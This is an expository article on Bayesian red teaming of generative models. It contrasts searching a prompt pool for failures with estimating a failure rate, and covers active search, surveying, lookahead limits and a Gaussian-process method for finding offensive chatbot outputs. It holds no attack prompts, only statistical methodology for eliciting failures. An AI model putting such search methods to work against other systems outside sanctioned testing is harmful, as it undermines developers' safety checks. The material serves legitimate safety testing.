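# Bayesian red teaming: searching a model for failures compared with estimating how often it fails

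## The two testing tasks and the terms they share

Bayesian red teaming is a way to test generative AI models, such as chatbots and image generators, for harmful or faulty outputs. A tester sends prompts to a model, notes which outputs are failures, and feeds the results into a statistical model that helps choose the next prompt. The aim is to find many failures with a limited number of prompts. Much of the same statistics can also be used to estimate how often a model fails.

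Suppose a tester can send a model only 500 prompts. The people who built the model might want examples of failures to repair. Or they might have to decide whether to release it, and so need an estimate of how often it fails, with a margin of error (usually a confidence interval). The tester would use the 500 prompts differently in each case.

Developers ask both questions but do not always separate them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes two "intertwined" goals of testing before release. One is to see how a model responds under stress, in situations that would almost never come up in ordinary use. The other is to understand its bad behaviour in general, which includes discovering new kinds and predicting how often each will occur. OpenAI pursues the second goal by replaying recent user conversations with the new model in place of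 the old one. It does not expect this method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends using it alongside red teaming.

Anthropic has built a separate tool for each task. Petri holds varied conversations with a model and flags the worrying ones. Bloom takes a single behaviour, generates many scenarios designed to provoke it, and reports the share in which it appears. A score of 0.5 means that the model showed the behaviour in half of Bloom's scenarios, but ordinary users might encounter it far less often. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of prompts.

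### What the tester works with

The *target model* is the generative model under test. It is a "black box" because the tester sees only its inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies that term to any system whose workings are either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a large neural network can be a black box even to someone who has a copy of it. The target model includes its settings, so a tester who changes one is, strictly, testing a different target model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is) among the settings that govern the output.

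A *query* is one prompt sent to the target model together with the output it returns, and the *budget* is the number of queries the tester can make. The *prompt pool* is the finite set of prompts the tester chooses from. Pools can be far larger than budgets. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Bayesian red teaming under that name, used pools of 63,000 to 1 million prompts. In one experiment, the budget for the pool of a million was 20,000 queries, enough to try one prompt in fifty.

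Testing also requires a *judge*, a person or classifier that decides which outputs are bad. Lee and colleagues mostly used classifiers that score an output between −1 and 1 for offensiveness, and counted any score above zero as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criteria the tester cares about, such as a company's policy as an expert would apply it. The judge approximates those criteria, often poorly. A *failure* is any output the judge marks as bad, so the judge's mistakes affect every count of failures.

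### The same prompt can fail once and then pass

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one run of a prompt is not enough to show how the model responds to it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) on 876 harmful requests. Each model received each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

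Some of that comes from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the highest in the experiment, 13 to 24% of prompts still got different labels across the five runs. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next word, 5 to 12% did. Some of the remaining variation comes from the judge. For one of the models, Larsen attributed at least 9 of 81 changes to the judge alone. It is unclear how well the percentages apply to much larger models.

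Agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps, also vary from run to run. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, repeated each test case and counted the case as failed if any run ended in an unsafe action. More runs could only raise the number of failed cases or leave it unchanged, and it rose for every model tested.

Each prompt $x$ has a failure probability, $\theta(x)$, which is the chance that the judge marks a fresh output to that prompt as a failure. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, define such a probability for any behaviour of interest. They add that if the judge is also inconsistent, the probability describes the model and the judge together. A few clean runs do not show that $\theta(x)$ is zero. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran each case four times and warned against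 reading either zero or four failures as proof of fixed behaviour. A prompt that fails one time in five, for example, will pass four runs in a row with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%.

### Hit rate and failure rate

The *hit rate* is the number of failures found divided by the number of queries made. If 60 of the tester's 500 queries fail, the hit rate is 12%, however the tester chose the prompts.

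The *failure rate* is the probability of failure on a prompt drawn at random from a stated population of prompts. Write $D(x)$ for the share of the population that prompt $x$ makes up. Then

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x D(x)\,\theta(x),$$

which is the average of the failure probabilities, with common prompts counting for more. Often the population of interest is actual use, and $D$ is then the *deployment distribution*: how often each kind of prompt occurs once people are using the model. Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024), in *TEL'M*, a proposed procedure for testing language models, make such a distribution one of the things a tester must specify. It can be a formula, or it can be a record, such as all the prompts that ChatGPT received in 2023.

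Suppose a model fails on 1% of coding questions and 20% of medical ones. If nine users in ten ask about code and the rest about medicine, the failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.9\%$. If the users split evenly, the same model's failure rate is 10.5%.

Papers on red teaming usually report an "attack success rate", the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This is a hit rate that describes what happened in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues show that it can also estimate a population quantity, but only after the researcher has stated a distribution over the attacker's goals, the criteria for success and the conditions of the attack. They argue that many published comparisons skip this step. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm,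 the scoring rule, the threat model (who is attacking, and with what means) and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Sequential testing and Bayesian testing

Testing is *sequential* when each result can change the next query. Human red teamers work this way without any statistics. If a prompt gets half of a forbidden answer, they reword it and try again. The alternative is to fix the whole list of queries in advance. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier automated methods for doing this, because they don't use what previous queries revealed.

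Testing is *Bayesian* when the tester describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it using the test results to get the *posterior*. Bayesian testing doesn't have to be sequential, since the tester can run a fixed list of tests and update at the end. Bayesian red teaming is sequential because the tester updates after each result, or each small batch of results, and uses the posterior to choose what to test next.

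The update for a single prompt is short enough to do by hand. Let $\theta$ be the prompt's failure probability. A tester with no idea of its value might start with a uniform prior, under which every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This prior is Beta(1,1), a member of the beta family. Beta$(a, b)$ has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, which is flat when $a = b = 1$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$.

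Now the tester runs the prompt four times and sees two failures and two passes. If the runs are independent, the probability of that result is proportional to $\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$. Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this and rescale so that the total probability is 1:

$$1 \times \theta^2(1-\theta)^2 \;\longrightarrow\; 30\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^2 .$$

The exponents are both 2, so $a$ and $b$ are both 3 and the posterior is Beta(3,3). In general, $r$ failures in $n$ runs turn a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ prior into

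$$\text{Beta}(\alpha + r,\; \beta + n - r),$$

the rule that Kher and colleagues use. Each failure adds one to the first number and each pass adds one to the second.

Beta(3,3) has a mean of 0.5, with 95% of its probability between about 0.15 and 0.85, so four runs have narrowed the range of plausible failure rates only a little. Four runs without a failure would have given Beta(1,5), which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the prompt fails more than a fifth of the time.

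With so few runs, the prior also strongly affects the estimate. A uniform prior has a mean failure rate of 50%, which is strange for a model that has had safety training. A tester who expected about 2% might start from Beta(1,49) instead. The same two failures in four runs then give Beta(3,51), with a mean of 5.6%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. More data would shrink this gap, and after 200 failures in 400 runs the means would be 45% and 50%.

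Kher and colleagues treat prompts as independent, so testing a prompt updates the posterior for that prompt only. This works for their benchmarks, which have 15 to 100 prompts, because they can run every prompt several times. But with a pool of a million prompts and 20,000 queries, nearly every posterior would still equal its prior at the end. Lee and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried prompt from the scores of similar prompts.

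The two groups also use their posteriors for different purposes. Kher and colleagues pick the prompt whose next run should most reduce uncertainty in a summary of the whole benchmark. Lee and colleagues look for a prompt that is likely to get a high offensiveness score and differs from the failures already found. Both procedures are sequential and Bayesian, but given the same results, they would often choose different queries.

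### Three tasks from safety engineering

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars had names for these aims before language models needed them. The survey by Corso and colleagues covers systems of this kind, which a tester usually runs in a simulator. The tester feeds in disturbances $x$, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian stepping out, and checks whether the outcome $f(x)$ satisfies a safety property $\psi$. A function $p(x)$ describes how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. The survey distinguishes three tasks:

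1. Falsification: find any $x$ such that $f(x) \notin \psi$, that is, any disturbance that leads to a failure.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among the disturbances that lead to a failure, find the one with the largest $p(x)$.
3. Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right]$, the probability that a disturbance drawn from $p$ leads to a failure.

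For a generative model, $x$ is a prompt, $p$ is the deployment distribution, and a violation of $\psi$ is a failure according to the judge. Because outputs vary from run to run, $\theta(x)$ replaces the yes-or-no indicator in the third task, and the formula becomes the failure rate given earlier. The second task would be to find the failing prompt that users are most likely to send. People rarely type exactly the same long prompt twice, so in practice this task makes more sense for kinds of prompts than for single prompts.

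Falsification is the only one of the three whose definition leaves out $p$, so a tester can do it without knowing how people will use the system, and a failure that nobody would meet in practice still counts. Corso and colleagues recommend it for discovering unknown failure modes and describe failure probability estimation as important for acceptance and certification.

Red teaming belongs with falsification. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", with no mention of frequency. Falsification as the survey defines it requires only one counterexample, but red teams want more. Lee and colleagues look for as many failures as the budget allows, while limiting how similar the failing prompts can be. Whether a tester should prefer many failures, severe ones or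 varied ones depends on the purpose of the search, and software engineers have long distinguished debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from operational testing, which imitates real use.

The third task, estimating a failure probability, may make the other two unnecessary when the input space has few dimensions. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out that their estimation method builds up a distribution of failures, from which a tester can identify both individual failures and the likeliest one. This is convincing for their main case study, a neural network that detects runways, because they varied only the angle of the aircraft's approach and its distance from the runway, and a tester can map a two-dimensional space fairly completely. Prompts can't be mapped so compactly. The simplest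 way to estimate a failure rate for them is to draw prompts at random, and if failures are rare, a random sample of 500 may contain very few.

### The example pool

The true number of failures in a real prompt pool is usually unknown, because finding it would mean running every prompt. The *example pool* is invented so that this number is known. It contains 10,000 prompts, of which 200 (2%) fail. Of these failures, 160 are in a cluster of 500 prompts that are similar enough for a person, or a program that compares texts, to recognize as a group. The other 40 are scattered among the remaining 9,500 prompts.

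To keep the arithmetic simple, each prompt in the example pool fails either on every run or on none, and the judge makes no mistakes. The tester has the 10,000 prompts and a budget of 500 queries, but does not know how many prompts fail or which ones. The budget equals the size of the cluster only by coincidence. The 2% is the failure rate for a prompt drawn uniformly at random from the pool. Users would see the same rate if they sent all these prompts equally often, and a higher rate if they sent the prompts in the cluster more often than the others.

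## Choosing the objective: find failures or measure their proportion

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) uses one mathematical framework for both finding failures and measuring how common they are. *Active search* means choosing queries to find as many members of a class as possible within a budget, as in fraud detection or drug discovery. *Active surveying* means choosing queries to estimate as precisely as possible what share of a set belongs to the class, as in an opinion poll.

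### Two ways to score the same results

In both tasks the tester queries prompts from a finite pool, and one query settles whether a prompt fails, as in the example pool. The tester also needs a statistical model that gives every untested prompt a probability of failing, based on the results so far. Garnett and colleagues assume the tester already has such a model, and their reasoning applies whichever one the tester picks.

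The tasks differ only in the *utility*, a number that scores a set of results. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the results so far, with $y_i = 1$ if the $i$-th query failed and $y_i = 0$ if it passed. Let $N$ be the unknown number of failing prompts in the whole pool. The two utilities are

$$u_{\text{search}}(\mathcal{D}) = \sum_i y_i, \qquad u_{\text{survey}}(\mathcal{D}) = -\operatorname{var}[N \mid \mathcal{D}].$$

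The search utility counts the failures found. The surveying utility is minus the posterior variance of $N$, the total number of failures in the pool, so it rises as the tester becomes more certain of $N$. Dividing $N$ by the pool size gives the failure rate for a prompt drawn uniformly at random from the pool.

In Bayesian decision theory, the best query is the one with the highest expected final utility. This is easiest to work out for the last query. Suppose a tester searching for failures has found $s$ of them and is considering a prompt that fails with probability $p$. The final count will be $s + 1$ with probability $p$ and $s$ otherwise, so its expected value is $s + p$. Since $s$ is the same for every prompt, the best choice is the prompt with the largest $p$.

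A surveying tester has to imagine both results for each candidate prompt $x$, work out the variance of $N$ that would remain after each, and average the two. The best choice is the prompt with the smallest average. A standard identity, the law of total variance, makes this rule easier to understand:

$$\operatorname{var}[N \mid \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[\operatorname{var}[N \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y]\big] + \operatorname{var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[N \mid \mathcal{D}, x, y]\big).$$

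The left side is the present uncertainty, which is the same for every candidate. Minimizing the first term on the right therefore means maximizing the second, which measures how far the result would move the estimate of $N$. If a prompt is certain to fail, its result cannot move the estimate, so querying it is useless for surveying even though it is the best possible last query for search.

### Three prompts, worked by hand

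Garnett and colleagues illustrate search with a set of three items. In the version adapted here, prompts A and B are linked, as two wordings of the same request might be, so either both fail, with probability 0.2, or both pass. Prompt C fails independently of them, with probability 0.3.

With one query left, a searching tester picks C, which has a 0.3 chance of failing, compared with 0.2 for A or B. A surveying tester picks A or B, even though they are less likely to fail, because querying either one removes more of the variance of $N$. The linked pair adds either 2 failures or none, which contributes $2^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ to the variance, while C contributes $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Querying A or B reveals the result for both and leaves a variance of 0.21, whereas querying C leaves 0.64.

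With two queries left, the best first query for finding failures also changes, to A. If A fails, B is certain to fail as well, so the tester finds two failures. If A passes, the tester moves on to C. The expected number of failures found is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.64$. Starting with C gives only $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.50$, because the tester then has one query left for the linked pair.

| Plan for two queries | Expected failures found | Expected variance left |
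| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B if A failed, otherwise C | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| C and A, in either order | 0.50 | 0 |

The first plan is best for search and the second is best for surveying. They differ when A fails. The searching tester then queries B, which adds a failure to the count but no information, and never learns about C. (A utility that rewards variety would value B less.) A searching tester who plans only one query ahead would query C and then A, which happens to be the perfect survey. Planning further ahead finds more failures here but leaves more uncertainty about the total.

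The same conflict appears in the example pool. Suppose the tester has recognized the cluster and treats the pool as two groups, the cluster and the other 9,500 prompts, each with its own unknown failure rate and a uniform prior. After querying 100 prompts from each group, the tester has seen 32 failures in the cluster and none outside it. The posteriors are Beta(33,69) for the cluster and Beta(1,101) for the rest, so the next prompt has about a 32% chance of failing if it comes from the cluster and about 1% if it comes from outside.

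The cluster is the obvious place to search for failures, but a tester estimating the total should query outside it, even though that query will almost certainly pass. Most of the uncertainty about the total lies there, among the 9,400 untested prompts. The posterior standard deviation of the number of undiscovered failures is about 92 outside the cluster and 21 inside. One more query outside would reduce the variance of $N$ by about 83 on average, compared with 5 for a query inside.

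### What happened in experiments

Garnett and colleagues first compared the rules on an artificial problem. They scattered 250 points over a unit square and labelled as positive every point within 0.25 of the centre or a corner. Each run began with one known positive, and a rule then chose ten more points, looking one step ahead. They repeated this 100 times.

The search rule concentrated on places where it had already found positives, including the centre. The surveying rule avoided the corners. A third rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the point whose probability of being positive is closest to one half, and it mostly chose points in the corners. Labels there were hard to predict, but a corner point has few neighbours, so its label gave little information about the rest of the square. Uncertainty sampling can therefore be a poor way to survey, even though its name suggests otherwise.

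The second experiment used a network of 38,079 computer science papers linked by citations. The positives were the 2,198 papers (about 5.8%) from NIPS, a machine learning conference. Many papers from closely related conferences were also in the network, which made the NIPS papers hard to pick out. The statistical model was simple. It estimated a paper's probability of being positive from the labels already known among its 50 nearest neighbours:

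$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{0.1 + \text{positive labelled neighbours}}{1 + \text{all labelled neighbours}}.$$

A paper with no labelled neighbours gets 0.1. One with three, of which two are positive, gets $2.1/4$, or about 0.53.

Starting from one NIPS paper, the search rule found an average of 167 more in 500 queries when it looked one step ahead, 180 with two steps and 187 with three. Random sampling would find about 29, so even a crude model can make search several times as productive. The three-step search had a hit rate of 37%, compared with a true share of 5.8% in the set, and it still missed more than nine tenths of the NIPS papers.

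To test surveying, Garnett and colleagues gave each method 75 queries on the same network. After every query they expressed the model's posterior for the share of NIPS papers as a beta distribution and calculated the likelihood of the true share under it. At first the surveying rule, uncertainty sampling and random sampling did about equally well. Later the surveying rule did clearly better than the other two, which continued to perform nearly identically.

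This is weaker evidence than the search result. The likelihood shows that the surveying rule put more belief near the right answer, but it does not measure how many percentage points the estimate was off or how often a 95% interval would contain the truth. Active surveying also deliberately introduces selection bias, which conventional surveys try to avoid. For example, a pollster might question people with many connections because their opinions better predict everyone else's. The model then has to correct for that bias, which it can do only if it describes the connections correctly.

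Searching for failures is less vulnerable to a bad model than estimating their proportion. Garnett (2023) points out in the textbook *Bayesian Optimization* that the sum of observed values depends on the data alone, while most other utilities also depend on the model. If a poor model leads a tester to search the wrong prompts, the tester will see this in the low number of failures found. A tester who uses a poor model to estimate the proportion can end up with a small variance around a wrong number and be unable to detect the error from the utility.

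### Why the best search is out of reach

Looking further ahead brought modest gains in the citation network, but Garnett and colleagues proved that the gains can be arbitrarily large. For any two lengths of lookahead, there are problems in which the longer one finds, on average, any chosen multiple of the positives that the shorter one finds.

Their proof uses groups of items that share a label, like prompts A and B. Suppose a pool contains 100 groups of 100 prompts. In each group, either every prompt fails, with probability 0.05, or none does. The pool also has 100 unrelated prompts, each of which fails with probability 0.051. The tester has 100 queries. A tester who looks one step ahead always picks the unrelated prompts, because 0.051 is more than 0.05, and expects to find about 5 failures. A tester who looks two steps ahead sees that one failure in a group guarantees another, and so tries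 one group after another until a prompt fails. This takes about 20 queries on average, and every later query finds another failure, so the expected total is about 81.

This suggests looking ahead to the end of the budget, but the calculation grows too fast. For each candidate prompt, the tester must consider both results, then every possible next prompt with both of its results, and so on. With $n$ untested prompts and $\ell$ steps, the work grows as $(2n)^\ell$. Garnett and colleagues pruned the search by calculating an upper limit on what each item could contribute and dropping any item that could not be the best choice. This saves time without changing the decision, but it requires a model in which a negative result never raises another item's probability. The table shows the average time to choose one query in the citation network.

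| Steps ahead | NIPS papers found in 500 queries | Time per choice, with pruning | Time per choice, without pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 167 | not needed | 0.002 seconds |
| 2 | 180 | 0.23 seconds | 166 seconds |
| 3 | 187 | 15 seconds | about 146 days |
| 4 | not tested | 12 minutes | about 30,500 years |

In general, a cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this growth. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) proved in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no polynomial-time policy can guarantee any fixed fraction, even 1%, of the failures that the best possible policy would find on average. A polynomial-time policy is one whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the pool size. The theorem assumes that both policies learn about the problem only by querying the statistical model for one item's probability at a time, given some set of results.

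The proof builds problems in which a small "secret set" of items encodes the location of a large "treasure" of positives. An algorithm has almost no chance of finding the treasure until it finds the secret set, and with limited computing time it will almost never do so. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) extends the result to searches with a second, easier way to check items, which doesn't help much even if its checks are always right. For a red team, the second way might be a fast classifier used alongside human judges.

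These are worst-case results. Garnett describes the constructions behind them as "somewhat unnatural", and a real prompt pool is unlikely to resemble them. But the theorems do rule out a fast search method with a guarantee for every pool, so a tester has to judge methods by how well they do on pools like the one at hand.

### What testers can do instead

Jiang and colleagues also proposed a practical substitute, which they call *efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS). It looks ahead to the end of the budget but simplifies what happens there, by pretending that the tester will make all the remaining queries at once, right after the next one. The best single batch is easy to find: it consists of the prompts with the highest probabilities of failing. With $r$ queries left, the score of a prompt $x$ is

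$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x, \mathcal{D}) + \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\text{sum of the } r - 1 \text{ highest probabilities after seeing } y\Big].$$

The first term is the chance of a failure now. The second is larger for prompts whose results could reveal a promising region, and it matters most when many queries remain. For prompt A in the three-prompt example, with two queries left, the score is $0.2 + (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.64$, which is the exact value. ENS always makes the same choices as the best policy on the last two queries.

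On a slightly different version of the citation network, ENS found an average of 189 NIPS papers in 500 queries, compared with 155 for two-step lookahead and 141 for one-step. (These numbers are not comparable with those from the earlier experiment, where the one-step rule found 167.) ENS was behind both for the first 80 queries because it was exploring, which helped only later. The planned budget matters for the same reason. After 100 queries, ENS had found about 31 papers with a budget of 100 and 26 with a budget of 900. A tester who plans for 900 queries and stops at 100 has used queries on exploration without getting the benefit.

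The advantage was smaller in drug discovery. Jiang and colleagues ran 120 searches for chemical compounds that act on particular biological targets, using two ways of describing the molecules. With one description, ENS found an average of 303 active compounds in 500 queries, compared with 297 for two-step lookahead and 289 for one-step. With the other, ENS found 276, two-step 261 and one-step 255. So one-step search can be good enough, and how much lookahead adds depends on how the positives are grouped. None of these experiments involved language models, so the size of the gain may be different for prompts.

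Jiang and colleagues also tried a more obvious approach to the drug problem. They trained the model on about 5,000 randomly chosen compounds and then tested the 500 it rated highest. This found only 189 with the first description, despite using ten times as many labels. Learning to classify a whole pool is a different task from finding positives in it. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) formalizes this difference for the simpler problem of finding one positive. When positives are common enough, a method that can learn an accurate classifier can also find a positive. The reverse does not hold, because in some problems one label is enough to find a positive but learning the classifier takes many.

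Sending queries in batches is faster but gives the tester fewer chances to react. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) reports a later set of drug searches in which ENS found about 295 active compounds with single queries. A version adapted to batches found about 264 when it had to choose 100 at a time, but small batches did no harm, and with five at a time it found 301. Lookahead also relies on the model's predictions about results the tester has not seen, and the same paper warns that lookahead might hurt if the model is wrong.

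ENS is also slow on very large pools. Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network to imitate ENS's choices on artificial problems where ENS runs quickly. The network then searched real databases, including one of 6.7 million items, with only a slight loss in performance. They wanted the speed of one-step search without its tendency to get stuck in a small region of positives.

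### How this differs from optimization and quadrature

Many of the methods in Bayesian red teaming come from *Bayesian optimization*, which looks for the input that gives the highest value of a function that is expensive to evaluate. If the function measures how offensive a model's output is, the aim is to find the single most offensive output. Garnett explains that the usual utility is the highest value found, so the other results don't count. Looking one step ahead with this utility gives *expected improvement*, a widely used acquisition rule. Active search adds up all the values instead, so a tester who finds ten moderately offensive outputs gets credit for all ten rather than only the most offensive one.

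This also explains why one-step rules are popular in optimization even though they can do so badly in search. In optimization, the highest value found can never exceed the true maximum, so the possible gains shrink as the tester gets closer to it. In search, every query can add one more failure until the budget runs out, and an early query that uncovers a new region keeps helping later queries find more failures.

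Noise also affects the two utilities differently. If a prompt's score changes from run to run, the highest observed score may be a fluke, and Garnett calls a utility based on it absurd when the noise is large. In a sum of scores, errors that average zero tend to cancel. Lee and colleagues present their method as Bayesian optimization, but they want many failures, so their goal is closer to active search.

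*Bayesian quadrature* is the counterpart of surveying. It estimates an integral,

$$Z = \int f(x)\,\pi(x)\,dx,$$

by choosing queries that make the posterior variance of $Z$ small. If $f(x)$ is a prompt's failure probability and $\pi(x)$ is the deployment distribution, $Z$ is the failure rate in actual use. Active surveying deals with a simpler case, in which the pool is finite, every prompt counts equally and each one either fails or passes.

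| Task | What the tester wants to end up with |
| --- | --- |
| Active search | As many failing prompts as possible |
| Active surveying | A precise count of the failing prompts in the pool |
| Bayesian optimization | The single prompt with the worst output |
| Bayesian quadrature | A precise average of the failure probability over a distribution |

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *binoculars for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*, describe optimization and quadrature as having "radically different objectives". They point out that if the tester models $f$ with a Gaussian process whose settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance, are fixed in advance, the posterior variance of $Z$ depends on where the tester queries but not on the results. The tester could therefore work out the best list of queries before sending the first one, and would gain nothing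 by adapting it as results came in.

Adapting becomes useful again when the tester must learn those settings from the data, or transforms $f$ because it cannot be negative. Jiang and colleagues regard both as common, and a failure probability cannot be negative either. Still, a good plan for measuring an average may need little or no revision as results come in, whereas a search needs its results to follow up a failure.

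## Running Bayesian red teaming step by step

Lee and colleagues tried their method on chatbots and other generative models that are far behind today's, but it treats the target model as a black box, so testers can use it on newer ones. The tester does the following:

1. Build a prompt pool.
2. Choose a judge that scores each output, and a threshold above which an output counts as a failure.
3. Query a few prompts picked at random from the pool.
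4. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that uses the scores so far to predict the score of every untried prompt.
5. Rate the untried prompts with an *acquisition rule*, a formula that turns the predictions into a choice. It favours high and uncertain predictions and penalizes prompts that resemble failures already found.
6. Query a small, varied batch of highly rated prompts.
7. Refit the surrogate to the enlarged record and repeat from step 5 until the budget runs out.

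Lee and colleagues began with 50 random queries and then sent batches of ten, so a budget of 20,000 queries means repeating the loop almost 2,000 times.

### The pool, the judge and the objective

Some of the pools came from published dialogue datasets, such as Bot Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Lee and colleagues made other pools by repeatedly prompting a language model for questions to ask someone. Generating them takes computing time but uses none of the budget, because it doesn't query the target model.

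For the chatbots, the judge was a classifier that scored the prompt and the reply together. Such a judge may give a harmless reply a high score because the prompt is offensive. For GPT-3, which continued a given text, the judge scored only the continuation. Lee and colleagues suggest raising the failure threshold above zero if the judge flags too many harmless outputs.

A graded score is much more useful here than a pass/fail verdict. In one of the pools, only about 0.8% of the prompts failed. Fifty random queries from such a pool contain no failures about two-thirds of the time, since $0.992^{50} \approx 0.67$. The surrogate would then have nothing to learn from pass/fail verdicts, but it could still learn from graded scores which prompts came closest to failing.

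Let $f(x)$ be the judge's score for the output to prompt $x$. Let $T$ be the set of prompts queried, $T^+$ the ones that failed, and $N$ the budget. Lee and colleagues state the objective as

$$\text{maximize } |T^+| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |T| = N, \quad \text{Self-BLEU}(T^+) < D,$$

where Self-BLEU measures how similar the failing prompts are to one another and $D$ is the most similarity the tester will accept. Lee and colleagues measure success by the hit rate, $|T^+|/N$, which they call the "red teaming success rate". No step of the method estimates a failure rate.

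The tester cannot solve this problem directly, because $f(x)$ is unknown until the query. The method therefore picks one prompt at a time, aiming for the untried prompt with the highest value of

$$L(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, g(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the Self-BLEU of the failures found so far plus $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on similarity. The tester can compute $g$ without a query, so only $f$ needs a surrogate.

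The method queries each prompt only once. This did no harm for most of the chatbots, because Lee and colleagues had them always output the most likely next word, so a second run would have given the same reply. If the target model samples words at random, the search may drop a prompt that passed by chance and would have failed on the next run. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that features of the prompts help predict which prompts with no failures so far will fail on further runs. A tester could therefore use a surrogate to choose which prompts to rerun as well as which new ones to try.

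### How the method measures similarity

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the words and short word sequences in one text also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU computes the BLEU of each text in a set, using all the others as references, and averages the results. Lee and colleagues counted single words and pairs of words. On their scale, 100 means complete overlap, so a lower score means a more varied set.

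The question "what do you think of cats" shares five of its six words and four of its five word pairs with its only reference, "what do you think of dogs". BLEU is the geometric mean of these two shares (with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference), which gives $\sqrt{5/6 \times 4/5} \approx 0.82$, or 82 points. With "are felines good pets" as the reference, the same question scores 0, although the subject is much closer.

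A larger set of failing prompts has more chances for overlap, so a method that finds more failures would score worse. Lee and colleagues therefore averaged Self-BLEU over 100 random subsets of 100 failing prompts each.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) points out that a model producing random words would get a perfect score. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested measures based on word sequences and found them poor at detecting differences in content, which people did far better than any automatic measure. The problem gets worse with low-quality sentences, on which the accuracy of measures based on word overlap fell below 40% in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025).

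A search that uses Self-BLEU could thus satisfy its limit with oddly worded prompts. Lee and colleagues added a fluency term to the objective, based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. With a suitable weight on this term, the average perplexity of the prompts fell from 133 to 94, with no loss in hit rate or variety. Self-BLEU also compares only the prompts, so differently worded prompts that all draw the same insult from a chatbot count as varied failures.

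### Predicting scores with a Gaussian process

The surrogate needs a measure of how similar prompts are. Lee and colleagues used a small pretrained network to turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown scores of all the prompts as draws from one joint normal distribution. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains that its two ingredients are a mean function, which is often a constant, and a *kernel*, which gives the covariance between any two inputs. The kernel usually makes nearby inputs strongly correlated. For two prompts whose embeddings have coordinates $c_i$ and $c_i'$, the one in the red-teaming paper is

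$$k(x, x') = s_0^2 \exp\Big(-\sum_i \frac{|c_i - c_i'|^{\nu}}{\beta_i}\Big).$$

The printed formula omits the minus sign, but without it distant prompts would be the most alike. The constant $s_0$ is the standard deviation of a prompt's score before any queries, and $\nu$ controls how smoothly scores vary. Each coordinate $i$ has its own scale $\beta_i$, and a large $\beta_i$ makes that coordinate almost irrelevant. Fitting the surrogate means choosing these constants to suit the results so far.

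Suppose the tester has queried the prompts $X$ and received the scores $y$. Let $K$ be the matrix of covariances among the queried prompts and $m$ the constant mean. The prediction for an untried prompt is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

$$\mu(x) = m + k(x, X)\,K^{-1}(y - m),$$
$$s^2(x) = k(x, x) - k(x, X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X, x).$$

The predicted mean starts at $m$ and moves according to the scores of similar prompts. The variance shrinks as queries accumulate nearby.

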